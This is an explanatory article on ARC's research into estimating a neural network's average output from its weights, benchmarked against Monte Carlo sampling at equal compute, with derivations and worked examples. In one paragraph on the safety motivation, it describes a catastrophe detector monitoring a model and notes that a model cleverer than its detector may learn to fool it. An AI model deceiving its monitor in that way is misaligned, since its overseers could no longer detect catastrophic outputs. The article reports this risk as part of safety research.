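# Beating Monte Carlo sampling at equal compute as a test of estimators that read a neural network's weights

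## Estimating a network's average output from its weights

A neural network turns one list of numbers, its input, into another, its output. Its average output is the mean over inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. Many quantities in machine learning are such averages, the most familiar being the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. People nearly always estimate these averages by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing random inputs, running the network on each and averaging the results. Another approach estimates the average from the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, without running the network on sampled inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has worked on this approach since 2022. It now judges its methods by whether they come closer to the true average than sampling does with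 the same amount of arithmetic.

### The network and the average

The simplest networks on which ARC has tried this are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An MLP alternates two operations: it multiplies by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers separately. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, write it as

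$$M(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)}\cdots\phi\big(W^{(2)}\,\phi\big(W^{(1)}x\big)\big)\cdots\big).$$

The input $x$ has $n$ entries and every $W$ is an $n \times n$ matrix. The width $n$ is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth $L$ is the number of hidden layers, those between input and output. A neuron's pre-activation is its value before $\phi$ is applied, and its activation is the value after. The usual choice of $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. The entries of the input are independent standard Gaussians. The weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $2/n$, a common starting point for training.

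That variance keeps the signal at a steady size from layer to layer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived it as follows. A pre-activation is a sum of $n$ products, each a weight times an activation from the layer below, so its mean square is $n$ times the weight variance times the mean square of an activation. ReLU throws away half the mean square of anything distributed symmetrically around zero. Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square by $\tfrac12 n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$, which equals 1 when the variance is $2/n$. A network whose layers each rescale the signal by some other factor $\beta$ rescales it by $\beta^L$ overall, and the signal explodes or dies away. In their experiments a 30-layer network learned from the $2/n$ start and stalled completely under an older rule that ignored the halving. (The first layer has no ReLU before it and strictly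 needs only $1/n$, but one stray factor of 2 does no harm, so they used $2/n$ throughout.)

The rule preserves the mean square but not, strictly, the variance, as *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains. The distinction matters here because the two differ by the square of the mean, and the mean is what the estimator is meant to estimate.

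The quantity sought is $\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}[M(X)]$, one number for each output neuron, for one particular network whose weights the estimator can read. In the vocabulary of statistical physics this is a *quenched* average: the weights came from a random draw, but they now stay put while the inputs vary. An *annealed* average runs over the draw of the weights. Take the smallest possible network, $M(x) = w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and suppose the draw gave $w = 1.3$:

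- Quenched: hold $w$ at 1.3 and average over $x$. The answer is $1.3/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.52$.
- Annealed: average over $w$ instead. The answer is 0, whatever $x$ is.

Getting the second answer doesn't require reading the weights. Wu and colleagues point out that the large literature on very wide random networks deals almost entirely with annealed questions about how the output for a given input is distributed over random weights. In their own work, the randomness of the weights comes in only when they evaluate an estimator by averaging its squared error over many networks.

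### One hidden layer by hand, and the trouble with two

With one hidden layer the quenched average has an exact formula. The pre-activation of hidden neuron $i$ is $z_i = \sum_j W^{(1)}_{ij}x_j$, a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is itself exactly Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_i^2 = \sum_j (W^{(1)}_{ij})^2$. The mean of its ReLU is a one-line integral:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)] = \int_0^\infty \frac{z}{\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2\sigma_i^2}\,dz = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

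Output neuron $k$ is a weighted sum of these activations, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so

$$\mathbb{E}[M(X)_k] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sum_i W^{(2)}_{ki}\,\sigma_i.$$

The hidden neurons are correlated because they all depend on the same input, but correlations don't affect the mean of a sum. The calculation takes about as much arithmetic as running the network once. A single run, however, gives a poor estimate of the mean. In a wide network with these weights, the true means have a typical size of about 0.8, while the output on one random input has a standard deviation of about 1.2.

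A second hidden layer spoils this. Its pre-activations are $u_k = \sum_i W^{(2)}_{ki}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$. Their means follow from the formula above, but the next step needs the mean of $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_k)$, and that depends on the whole distribution of $u_k$. A case with two neurons and hand-picked weights is small enough to work through. Let

$$z_1 = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2, \qquad z_2 = 1.2x_1 - 0.5x_2, \qquad u = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2).$$

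The standard deviations of $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 and 1.3, so the mean of $u$ is exactly $-0.3/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $-0.12$. If $u$ were Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the mean of its ReLU would be $\mu\,\Phi(\mu/s) + s\,\Phi'(\mu/s)$, where $\Phi$ and $\Phi'$ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard Gaussian.

That formula requires the variance of $u$. If the two activations are treated as independent, their variances add up to 0.92 and the estimate is 0.325. But both neurons take $x_1$ and $x_2$ as inputs, and their activations have a covariance of 0.086. Including it lowers the variance of $u$ to 0.74 and the estimate to 0.288. The true value is 0.226, which can still be computed in two dimensions by integrating over the plane. The remaining error comes from the shape of the distribution. On 29% of inputs, both pre-activations are negative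 and $u$ is exactly zero, which never happens with a Gaussian.

The problem is more severe with two neurons than in a wide network, where $u_k$ adds up hundreds of weakly related terms and is close to Gaussian. Wu and colleagues put the typical covariance between two different neurons at no more than order $1/\sqrt n$. But there are about $n^2/2$ such pairs, and errors in each layer carry over to the next. Even if the pre-activations were exactly Gaussian, the covariances would be awkward to compute. Gabriel Wu (2025) notes in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* that the covariance of two rectified Gaussians with general means involves the two-dimensional Gaussian distribution function, which has no closed form. So beyond one hidden layer the practical aim is a good approximation. The methods ARC tests, known as cumulant propagation, carry a summary of these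 correlations and departures from the Gaussian forward through the layers.

### Heuristic and mechanistic estimators

In the small example, we first presumed that two things were unrelated, then noticed a connection and revised the estimate from 0.325 to 0.288. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) tries to make this style of reasoning precise. It starts from the default guess $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$ for quantities with no known relation. Number theorists use this guess all the time. A whole number near $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$, so if $x$ and $x+2$ are prime independently of each other, there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of primes two apart below $N$. But if $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is also odd and hence twice as likely to be prime. Together, this and similar corrections raise the estimate by about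 30%. This reasoning is not a proof, and it can go badly wrong. The default guess predicts just as many prime pairs of the form $x$ and $x+1$, because it ignores the fact that one of the two is always even.

A heuristic estimator, in their sense, is an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of formal arguments about it, and returns a best guess at its value. They modelled it on a proof verifier, but unlike a verifier, it always returns a number, even without a complete proof. Adding arguments does not always make the estimate more accurate. Suppose the quantity is the sum of three unknown signs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the first guess is 0. A proof that the first sign is $+1$ moves the guess to 1. If the other two signs are $-1$, the sum is $-1$, so a valid argument has increased the error from 1 to 2.

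It is reasonable to require that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes this principle and illustrates it with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. Before any digits are computed, the sensible estimate is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. Computing the first digit, a 5, raises the estimate to 90.5, and computing the second, a 4, returns it to 90. After all twenty, the estimate reaches the correct value, 78. If the estimator could have predicted that the digits would be low, it should have started below 90. The principle proved difficult to formalize, and neither paper produced a general-purpose estimator with all the desired properties.

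Plain Monte Carlo sampling satisfies the 2022 definition, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix. They therefore distinguished a narrower class of *deductive* estimators, which derive the answer from the definition of the thing under study, from sampling, which they called *inductive* because it generalises from observed cases. Gabriel Wu's thesis illustrates the difference with a circuit that maps $n$ bits to 0 or 1 and outputs 1 on each of a hundred observed inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of about 1 for the average. A deductive estimator that started at one half adjusts its estimate only for those hundred inputs, so when $n$ is large the estimate stays almost exactly one half until an argument from the circuit's structure changes it.

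On the evidence given, the sampler's answer is clearly more likely to be right. The argument for deduction is that it would explain why the average has the value it does, whereas sampling only shows that there must be an explanation. Banning random numbers does not separate sampling from deduction, because a procedure that uses a fixed, random-looking list of test inputs is deterministic but is still sampling.

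The Alignment Research Center (ARC) currently calls the narrower class *mechanistic*, a term that also has no formal definition. Wu and colleagues chose it because the methods involve reasoning about the mechanisms inside the network, as does mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Interpretability researchers mostly want explanations that a person can follow, but ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows explanations as large and unreadable as the network, as long as an algorithm can turn them into an estimate.

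### The average ARC wants in the end

That 2025 post also gives the purpose of this work, which is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from trained AI models. Let $M$ be a trained model and $C$ a catastrophe detector, a second system that examines what $M$ produces and returns 1 if acting on it would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of $C(M(x))$ over a distribution of inputs is then the probability of a catastrophe. In ARC's scheme, one search adjusts the distribution of inputs to raise this probability, while another adjusts $M$ to lower it. Both searches need a usable estimate, but sampling returns zero until a catastrophe appears in the sample. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions hold together, each has a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the model shows them to be independent. Multiplying gives a probability of $10^{-18}$. Estimating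 this by sampling catastrophes directly would take around $10^{18}$ runs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million. Even with a better estimator, a model cleverer than its detector may learn to fool it, which ARC treats as a separate problem. ARC studies random networks first because every network starts out as one. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* likens them to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and training to the much harder inductive step.

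## Why plain Monte Carlo sampling is the reference point

On a random network, the method that ARC's estimators have to beat fits on one line. Fix the network, choose one output neuron, and write $Y$ for its value on a random input. Plain sampling draws $N$ independent inputs, runs the network on each to obtain $Y_1,\ldots,Y_N$, and returns their average:

$$\hat\mu_N=\frac1N\sum_{r=1}^{N}Y_r.$$

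### The error of plain sampling

Let $\mu$ be the true mean of $Y$ and $\sigma^2$ its variance. Each $Y_r$ has mean $\mu$, so the average of $N$ of them has mean $\mu$ too. This makes the estimator unbiased: any single estimate will miss, but over repeated attempts the misses average out to zero. Squaring the error gives their typical size:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat\mu_N-\mu)^2\big]=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{r,s}\mathbb E\big[(Y_r-\mu)(Y_s-\mu)\big]=\frac{1}{N^2}\cdot N\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

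The $N$ terms with $r=s$ contribute $\sigma^2$ each, and the rest contribute nothing because the inputs are independent. In the wide network with one hidden layer, $\sigma$ is about 1.2, so the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error, or MSE) is 0.12 after a hundred runs and 0.012 after ten thousand.

The number of input entries does not appear in this formula, which is unusual among numerical methods. A grid with ten points along each axis needs 100 points for an input with two entries and $10^{256}$ for one with 256, whereas ten thousand random inputs give an MSE of $\sigma^2/10{,}000$ in both cases.

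Depth doesn't appear either, but it affects the error indirectly through $\sigma^2$. With weights of variance $2/n$, the mean square of an output neuron in a very wide ReLU network is 2 at any depth. But deeper networks give more similar outputs for different inputs, so the squared mean makes up more of that 2 and the variance makes up less. The variance falls from about 1.4 with one hidden layer to 0.64 with four and 0.33 with eight. A deeper network therefore needs fewer runs to reach the same absolute error, but each run takes more compute, so the total compute stays roughly the same over this range.

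The typical error of plain Monte Carlo sampling shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, part of the documentation for a contest on this estimation problem, gives an example of the compute required. One run of a network with width 256 and eight layers takes about a million arithmetic operations. An accuracy of 1% takes roughly 10,000 runs, or ten billion operations. By the same scaling, an accuracy of 0.1% would take a trillion operations.

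### Measuring error in samples

An MSE of 0.001 means little unless we know how much the output varies. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 10 makes every squared error 100 times larger without changing the estimation problem. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the MSE by $\sigma^2$, the variance of one forward pass. On this variance-normalized scale, plain sampling with $N$ samples scores exactly $1/N$ for any network.

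The scale also converts any estimator's error into an equivalent number of samples. An estimator with a normalized MSE of 0.0001 is as accurate as 10,000 samples, even if it never ran the network. With one hidden layer, always guessing zero has a normalized MSE of about 0.47, so it is about as accurate as two samples. With eight hidden layers, the means are large compared with the variation around them, so guessing zero has a normalized MSE of about 5 and is less accurate than a single sample.

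To judge whether an estimator was worth using, one also has to know what it cost. Suppose the estimator with normalized error 0.0001 uses as much arithmetic as 100 runs. There are two ways to express its advantage:

- At equal compute, sampling can afford 100 runs and has a normalized error of 0.01, which is 100 times larger.
- At equal error, sampling needs 10,000 runs, which is 100 times more compute.

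The two factors agree because sampling error is inversely proportional to compute. Let one run cost $c$, so that sampling with a budget $C$ has MSE $\sigma^2c/C$. If an estimator reaches error $E$ with budget $C$, sampling's error at the same budget is larger by the factor

$$\frac{\sigma^2c/C}{E}=\frac{\sigma^2c}{CE}.$$

Sampling needs a compute budget of $\sigma^2c/E$ to reach error $E$, and dividing that budget by $C$ gives the same expression. Wu and colleagues can therefore describe their result as outperforming sampling "by a factor of over 100" in MSE, while the Alignment Research Center describes it as reaching equal MSE with less than a hundredth of the operations.

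The reduction in error matches the reduction in compute only when error is measured as MSE and the baseline is plain sampling. A hundredfold reduction in MSE is a tenfold reduction in typical error. Against a method whose MSE fell as $1/C^2$, which quasi-Monte Carlo can come close to on smooth low-dimensional problems, a hundredfold reduction in MSE would equal only a tenfold reduction in compute.

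### Why ARC chose it

Machine learning already relies on sampling. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, estimates the loss from a small sample at every step. Wu and colleagues remark that people rarely question this, and compare it to estimating a one-dimensional integral from random points, which works but which nobody would do if the integral had a known closed form. Sampling isn't necessarily the best method, but because it is the default, anyone proposing a new estimator has to show that it improves on sampling.

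Sampling is also always available as a baseline. It works the same way on a random network, a trained one or a program that isn't a neural network, and it needs no access to the weights. It doesn't need a formula for the input distribution either, since a collection of examples will do, whereas ARC's estimators start from a distribution written down mathematically. Because sampling produces an answer at every compute budget, it can be compared with crude estimators that use little compute and with accurate ones that use a lot.

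Plain sampling makes no use of a network's structure, so an estimator that beats it may have gained something by reading the weights. But a sampler that chooses its test inputs more cleverly can also beat plain sampling while treating the network as a black box. A win is therefore evidence about structure only if the estimator did more than choose better inputs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also had a more practical reason for using sampling as the reference point. Its earlier work on heuristic estimators had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". An estimate can be mechanistic and still be useless. As ARC's *AlgZoo* points out, an estimated accuracy of 10% for a network choosing among ten numbers is mechanistic, because it follows from the number of options without reading any weights. With sampling as the benchmark, ARC could say that such an estimate was too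 weak and by how much.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also credits the change of target with improving its methods. The general algorithm, cumulant propagation, dates from its 2022 paper, but ARC writes that it found the details needed for low error only because it had set out to beat sampling. This is ARC's own account, and there is no way to know what its researchers would have found with a different target.

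AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows that sampling is much harder to match on some networks than on others. Its smallest case study is a 10-parameter recurrent network, which reads its input one number at a time and is trained to report which of two numbers is the second largest. ARC's researchers worked out from the weights that the network's decision boundary almost coincides with the line where the two numbers are equal. Where it deviates, two coefficients that should match differ by about one part in $2^{11}$. They calculated that the network therefore gives wrong answers on about 1 in $2\pi\times2^{11}$ inputs, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to do as well. For a 432-parameter network of the same family, ARC says that even matching sampling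 would be a major research breakthrough.

### Other possible yardsticks

Absolute error, the simplest alternative, depends on the scale of the quantity being estimated and ignores compute, and normalization fixes only the first problem. A normalized MSE of 0.0001 would be excellent for an estimator that used the compute of one run, but poor for one that used the compute of a million. Judging an estimator therefore requires a reference for how much accuracy to expect from a given amount of compute, and sampling provides one at every budget.

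Requiring the exact answer instead would fail nearly every method without ranking them, because a formula gives that answer for one hidden layer but exact calculation is usually out of reach for deeper networks. Requiring a proven bound is less strict. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Checking every possible input gave the tightest bound but made the proof very long, while a trivial proof showed only that the accuracy was at least 0%. Proofs in between used some of the network's structure, and the shorter they were, the looser their bounds.

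ARC's explanation is that a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between parts of the network, even parts that are effectively unrelated. It is generally hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though it is widely believed. When ARC estimated the same transformer's accuracy by approximating the error terms instead of bounding them, it came much closer to the true value than the proofs had. This improvement counts in a test that scores estimators by MSE, but not in one based on guaranteed bounds.

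Human understanding is the usual goal of interpretability research, but it is hard to score. For example, the 432-parameter network in AlgZoo finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One of them holds the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent. The researchers learned enough to build a 22-neuron network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. Yet they couldn't use what they had learned to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately, because the other 11 neurons were mostly more densely connected and small approximation errors built up. A reader might reasonably call this real understanding, but in the comparison with sampling it counts only if it leads to a numerical estimate, which is a drawback of the benchmark even though it makes the results clearer.

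The most serious alternative is ARC's own earlier measure, surprise accounting. It measures how surprising a fact remains, in bits, once an explanation is available. The total combines the surprise of the coincidences that the explanation had to point out with the remaining improbability. ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit, since it could have been an AND. But an OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each output now carries only $\log_2(4/3)$ bits of surprise.

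| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The full explanation is in the last row, where one half of the circuit computes the exact negation of the other half, and "A or not A" is always true. In the row above it, the NOT-gate pattern adds 15 bits and saves barely more than that, which shows how strict the accounting is.

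Unlike a comparison with sampling, surprise accounting has a defined endpoint. In AlgZoo, ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it. Beating sampling by a factor of 100 does not show whether a factor of 10,000 was possible.

But the measure isn't directly connected to the amount of computation. In ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network, which totaled about 40 bits, deductions that didn't depend on the particular weights added nothing to the total, however much work they might take. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, also recalls that the group made some progress with requirements stated in bits but found it confusing to explain why any particular requirement was necessary. The reason for requiring an estimate is obvious when somebody needs the quantity being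 estimated. ARC still regards full understanding in the surprise-accounting sense as the harder of the two goals.

### What a hundred identical outputs are worth

The contest between the two kinds of estimator is uneven in one respect, because sampling may generalize from the inputs it has seen and ARC forbids this to its own methods. Gabriel Wu's circuit, with its hundred outputs of 1, has already shown how far apart the two answers can be. In the Alignment Research Center's version, a crude argument from the structure of a network with $n$ input bits suggests an average of 0 instead of one half. Sampling still answers 1, while a mechanistic estimator with no further explanation should return

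$$\frac{100\cdot1+(2^n-100)\cdot0}{2^n}=\frac{100}{2^n},$$

or about 0.0001 with 20 input bits.

Sampling relies on the assumption, as Hilton describes it, that whatever made the output large on the sampled inputs is probably at work on other inputs too. That inference is sound if the inputs were drawn at random rather than picked by hand, because the chance of missing exceptions can then be calculated. If 5% of all inputs gave 0, the chance of missing them all in 100 draws would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The hundred identical outputs are therefore strong evidence that the average is above 0.95, but weak evidence that it is exactly 1, since a network that gave 0 on 1% of inputs would still give 1 on all 100 draws 37% of the time.

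If the network always returns 1, the mechanistic estimate is wrong by nearly the entire possible range, and sampling is far more accurate. ARC accepts this, but believes that such a regularity always has a short explanation and that an estimator given that explanation could also return 1. Allowing the estimator to generalize from examples would remove the problem, but it would also make the comparison meaningless, because any estimator could then match sampling by drawing samples itself.

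### Equal error, different kinds of mistake

For one fixed network, the MSE of any estimator splits into two parts:

$$\text{MSE}=(\text{bias})^2+\text{variance}.$$

Plain sampling is unbiased, so its error is all variance, while the error of a deterministic mechanistic estimator is all bias because it returns the same number every time. The two methods can have the same MSE but differ in almost every other way that matters to a user.

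We can estimate a sampler's error from the spread of its outputs. If $N$ outputs have sample standard deviation $s$, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt N$, and for large $N$ the true mean lies within two standard errors of the average about 95% of the time. This estimate can fail when the sample misses rare outputs. If one input in a hundred gives 0 and the rest give 1, a sample of a hundred might contain only 1s, and the calculated standard error would be zero. Rare events are difficult to sample for the same reason. In less extreme cases the error estimate is reliable, and the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with more runs.

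Repeating a mechanistic calculation doesn't show how large its error is. Wu acknowledges that deductive estimates often have no provable bounds on their accuracy, while inductive ones can have probabilistic guarantees. More compute doesn't reliably reduce the error. ARC's algorithms can use more compute to track more detailed statistics of each layer. This lowers the error in wide networks, but Wu and colleagues found that it can make the estimate worse in narrow ones.

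The difference between noise and bias would matter in training, where an optimizer uses thousands of gradient estimates in succession. Much of the unbiased noise cancels over many steps, while a persistent bias can keep pushing the weights in the same direction. Two gradient estimators with equal MSE could therefore lead to quite different networks.

One close estimate may be luck, so ARC judges a method by its average squared error over many networks. For trained networks, it proposes averaging over training runs with different random seeds or, with less compute, over copies of one network with noise added to the weights. This average describes the collection as a whole. An average normalized error of 0.0001 could come from an error of 0.01 on one network in every hundred and almost none on the rest. The sampling law $\sigma^2/N$, however, holds for each network separately.

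Checking a mechanistic estimate on a single network requires a separate reference value, which in practice also comes from sampling. If the estimate has a normalized squared error of 0.0001, a check with 10,000 samples has noise as large as the error it is meant to measure. Reducing the noise to a tenth of that error takes a million samples, and their average would be a better estimate than the one being tested.

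## The conjecture that sampling can always be matched

ARC conjectures that for any computation that starts from a random input, and not only for random networks, some mechanistic estimator can find the average output at least as accurately as plain sampling does in the same time. Eric Neyman set out this *matching sampling principle* in November 2025, in the post that announced ARC's new target. The principle is only partly formal, and the reasons for believing it concern structure and explanation in general.

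### What the principle requires

Let $M$ be an architecture, meaning a program with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as a neural network and its weights. It takes two strings of random bits, a context $c$ and an input $x$, and returns a number $M_\theta(c,x)$. An estimator $\mathbb G_M$ has to find the average of that number over $x$. It receives $\theta$, $c$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and an explanation $\pi$, which is a string describing the structure of $M_\theta$. In the version that the Alignment Research Center stands behind, for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $\mathbb G_M$, such that for every $\theta$ there is an explanation $\pi$ of length at most $O(|\theta|)$, such that for every $\varepsilon>0$:

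1. $\mathbb G_M$ runs in time $O\big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\big)$.
2. Its squared error, averaged over contexts, satisfies
$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(\mathbb G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
3. $\mathbb G_M$ is mechanistic.

The time limit and the error limit match the running time and error of plain sampling with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, for instance, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs and must reach a normalized error of 1/10,000.

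The estimator comes before the parameters in the conjecture, so one algorithm has to work for every network of a given architecture, including networks whose weights an adversary picked to defeat it. The explanation may depend on the weights, but it comes before the tolerance and doesn't depend on the context, so the same explanation has to work for every level of accuracy and every context.

Neyman's first attempt had no context, and it failed because the explanation $\pi$ could contain the answer. If a network maps $n$ bits to 0 or 1, its average output is a whole number divided by $2^n$, which takes about $n$ bits to write down. The estimator could copy this number from $\pi$ and have no error, even if $\pi$ contained nothing about how the network works.

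With a context $c$, each value of $c$ has its own average. A context of 100 bits has about $10^{30}$ values, so an explanation of a trillion bits could store answers for fewer than one in $10^{18}$ of them. Stored answers would almost never help for a random $c$, but a description of how the network works might help every time. If the context is very short, the explanation can store every answer, so the principle is meaningful only for architectures with too many contexts to list.

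The error limit applies to the average over contexts because requiring it for every context would be too strict. The context could be a program that $M$ runs on $x$. If an adversary chose that program, the estimator would have to predict the program's average output from an explanation that can't mention the program.

A principle about all architectures may sound too broad to test, but one architecture covers the rest. A universal Turing machine runs whatever program it receives, so any other architecture can run on it, with parameters longer by only a fixed amount. An estimator that satisfied the principle for this one machine would therefore settle it for all of them. (To keep running time out of the problem, Neyman stops every program after a million steps.)

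The principle also nearly covers samplers more sophisticated than plain Monte Carlo. Any unbiased sampler can be treated as an architecture whose input $x$ is the sampler's random numbers. With $\varepsilon=1$, the principle then implies that there is a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as the sampler and has a squared error no larger than the sampler's variance. This argument is incomplete because the principle allows a different estimator for each architecture, and here the architecture changes whenever the sampler takes more samples.

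Wu and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a mechanistic procedure can match *any* estimation procedure if it has access to the process that selected the parameters. This conjecture, which they call bold, would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of their strategies.

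### The undefined word

If we drop the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic, plain sampling satisfies the principle with an empty explanation, because its time and error limits are those of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. Everything the principle adds to elementary statistics therefore depends on this requirement.

According to the 2025 post, "mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC's researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. The researcher Mike Winer warns in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026), a personal account, that readers will not come away with a complete sense of the concept. The published summary of Hilton's 2025 talk describes the principle as potentially a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. It can't be one in its present form, because it uses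 the word "mechanistic" itself.

Winer's working rule is that a mechanistic estimator must never assume, for any object, that behavior it hasn't seen resembles behavior it has seen. Because the rule covers any object, it also applies to parts of the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator must not conclude from this that they are correlated in general, even if it worked out the distribution of the samples mechanistically.

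His example is the fraction of whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. Those numbers score $+1$, all others score $-1$, and the problem is to find the average score. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen numbers have a total score of 40. Sampling divides the total by 1,000 and gives 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can use the same numbers, but it divides the total by $2^{30}$ and gives about 0.00000004. Its initial estimate is zero, which assumes that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score can't be used to predict another's. It therefore corrects the estimate only for the numbers it has checked, as with the hundred identical outputs.

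If the scores behave like independent coin flips, the true average is around $2^{-15}$, or 0.00003. The mechanistic estimate is then wrong by about that much, while an estimate from 1,000 samples is typically wrong by 0.03, a thousand times more. But if the scores have a hidden pattern, the mechanistic estimate could be very inaccurate. Mathematicians proved long ago that the two scores are equally common in the limit. When Winer wrote in June 2026, they had not proved that the scores cancel about as thoroughly as coin flips would, though he noted that this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

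The example departs from the 2025 post's rough test of whether an estimator avoids random or pseudorandom sampling. Winer allows an estimator to choose at random what to examine, as long as it doesn't then treat what it examined as typical of the rest.

This narrows the concept but doesn't settle it, because both estimates follow from a starting assumption. If we assumed instead that the $+1$ scores make up some unknown fraction of the total, with every fraction equally likely, we could use ordinary probability theory to derive an estimate very close to 0.04 from the 1,000 observed scores. To call one calculation deduction and the other extrapolation, we have to say which assumptions a mechanistic estimator may start from, and ARC has no general answer to that.

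### The argument for the principle

The argument in the 2025 post starts with a circuit that takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A crude calculation that ignores correlations between its gates gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs, which give a standard error of 0.005. A mechanistic estimator has to detect it without sampling.

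If the circuit's $2^{100}$ outputs were independent coin flips, their average would almost certainly be within $10^{-14}$ of 0.5. A deviation of 0.01 is far too large to be chance, so ARC infers that something in the circuit's structure causes it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this general idea the no-coincidence principle. Paul Christiano, who became ARC's executive director again in 2026, defends it in *Returning to ARC* by citing the record of mathematics and physics. When a computational experiment gives a surprising result, such as billiard balls gathering at one side of a table, people have almost always explained it eventually. He considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. However, the record comes from systems simple enough for people to study, and he acknowledges that nobody can yet explain a large language model this way.

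The structure might be that several gates use the same input. For example, the circuit $(x_1 \wedge x_2)\wedge(x_2\wedge x_3)$ returns 1 only if all three bits are 1. The crude calculation gives each bracket a probability of 1/4 and multiplies the two to get 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, and the crude calculation is too low because it counts $x_2$ twice. An explanation that identifies the shared input lets the estimator correct its answer without running the circuit.

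Alternatively, the output might depend on only 10 of the 100 bits, for reasons that are hard to see. There are then 1,024 cases, and if their outputs are effectively random, an average of 0.49 is unremarkable because the typical deviation from 0.5 is about 0.016. The explanation needs to identify only the 10 relevant bits, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 cases to get the exact answer. This takes about a tenth of the runs needed to detect the discrepancy by sampling.

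The principle also requires structure to have a short description. ARC argues that if an object had much more independent structure than it has bits, that would itself be an "outrageous coincidence". A counting argument supports part of this. Fewer than one in $2^k$ strings of a given length has a description more than $k$ bits shorter than itself, so most strings can't be compressed much. The exceptions include strings with a rare and easily stated property.

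But a short description may be useless as an explanation. Winer's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing network, which trained only on games against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight, and they fit in a short program, but one would have to repeat the training to learn anything from it. Winer suggests that a usable explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

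The 2025 post proposed an *efficient* compression, a shorter program that rebuilds $\theta$ in time proportional to its length. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would first find an estimator that works for any parameters with no such compression. For all other parameters, it would supply the compressed version as the explanation. By May 2026, ARC no longer thought this would work as stated, because a network might begin by applying to its own weights a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The structure that matters could then be in the function's output, and compressing the weights might not reveal it.

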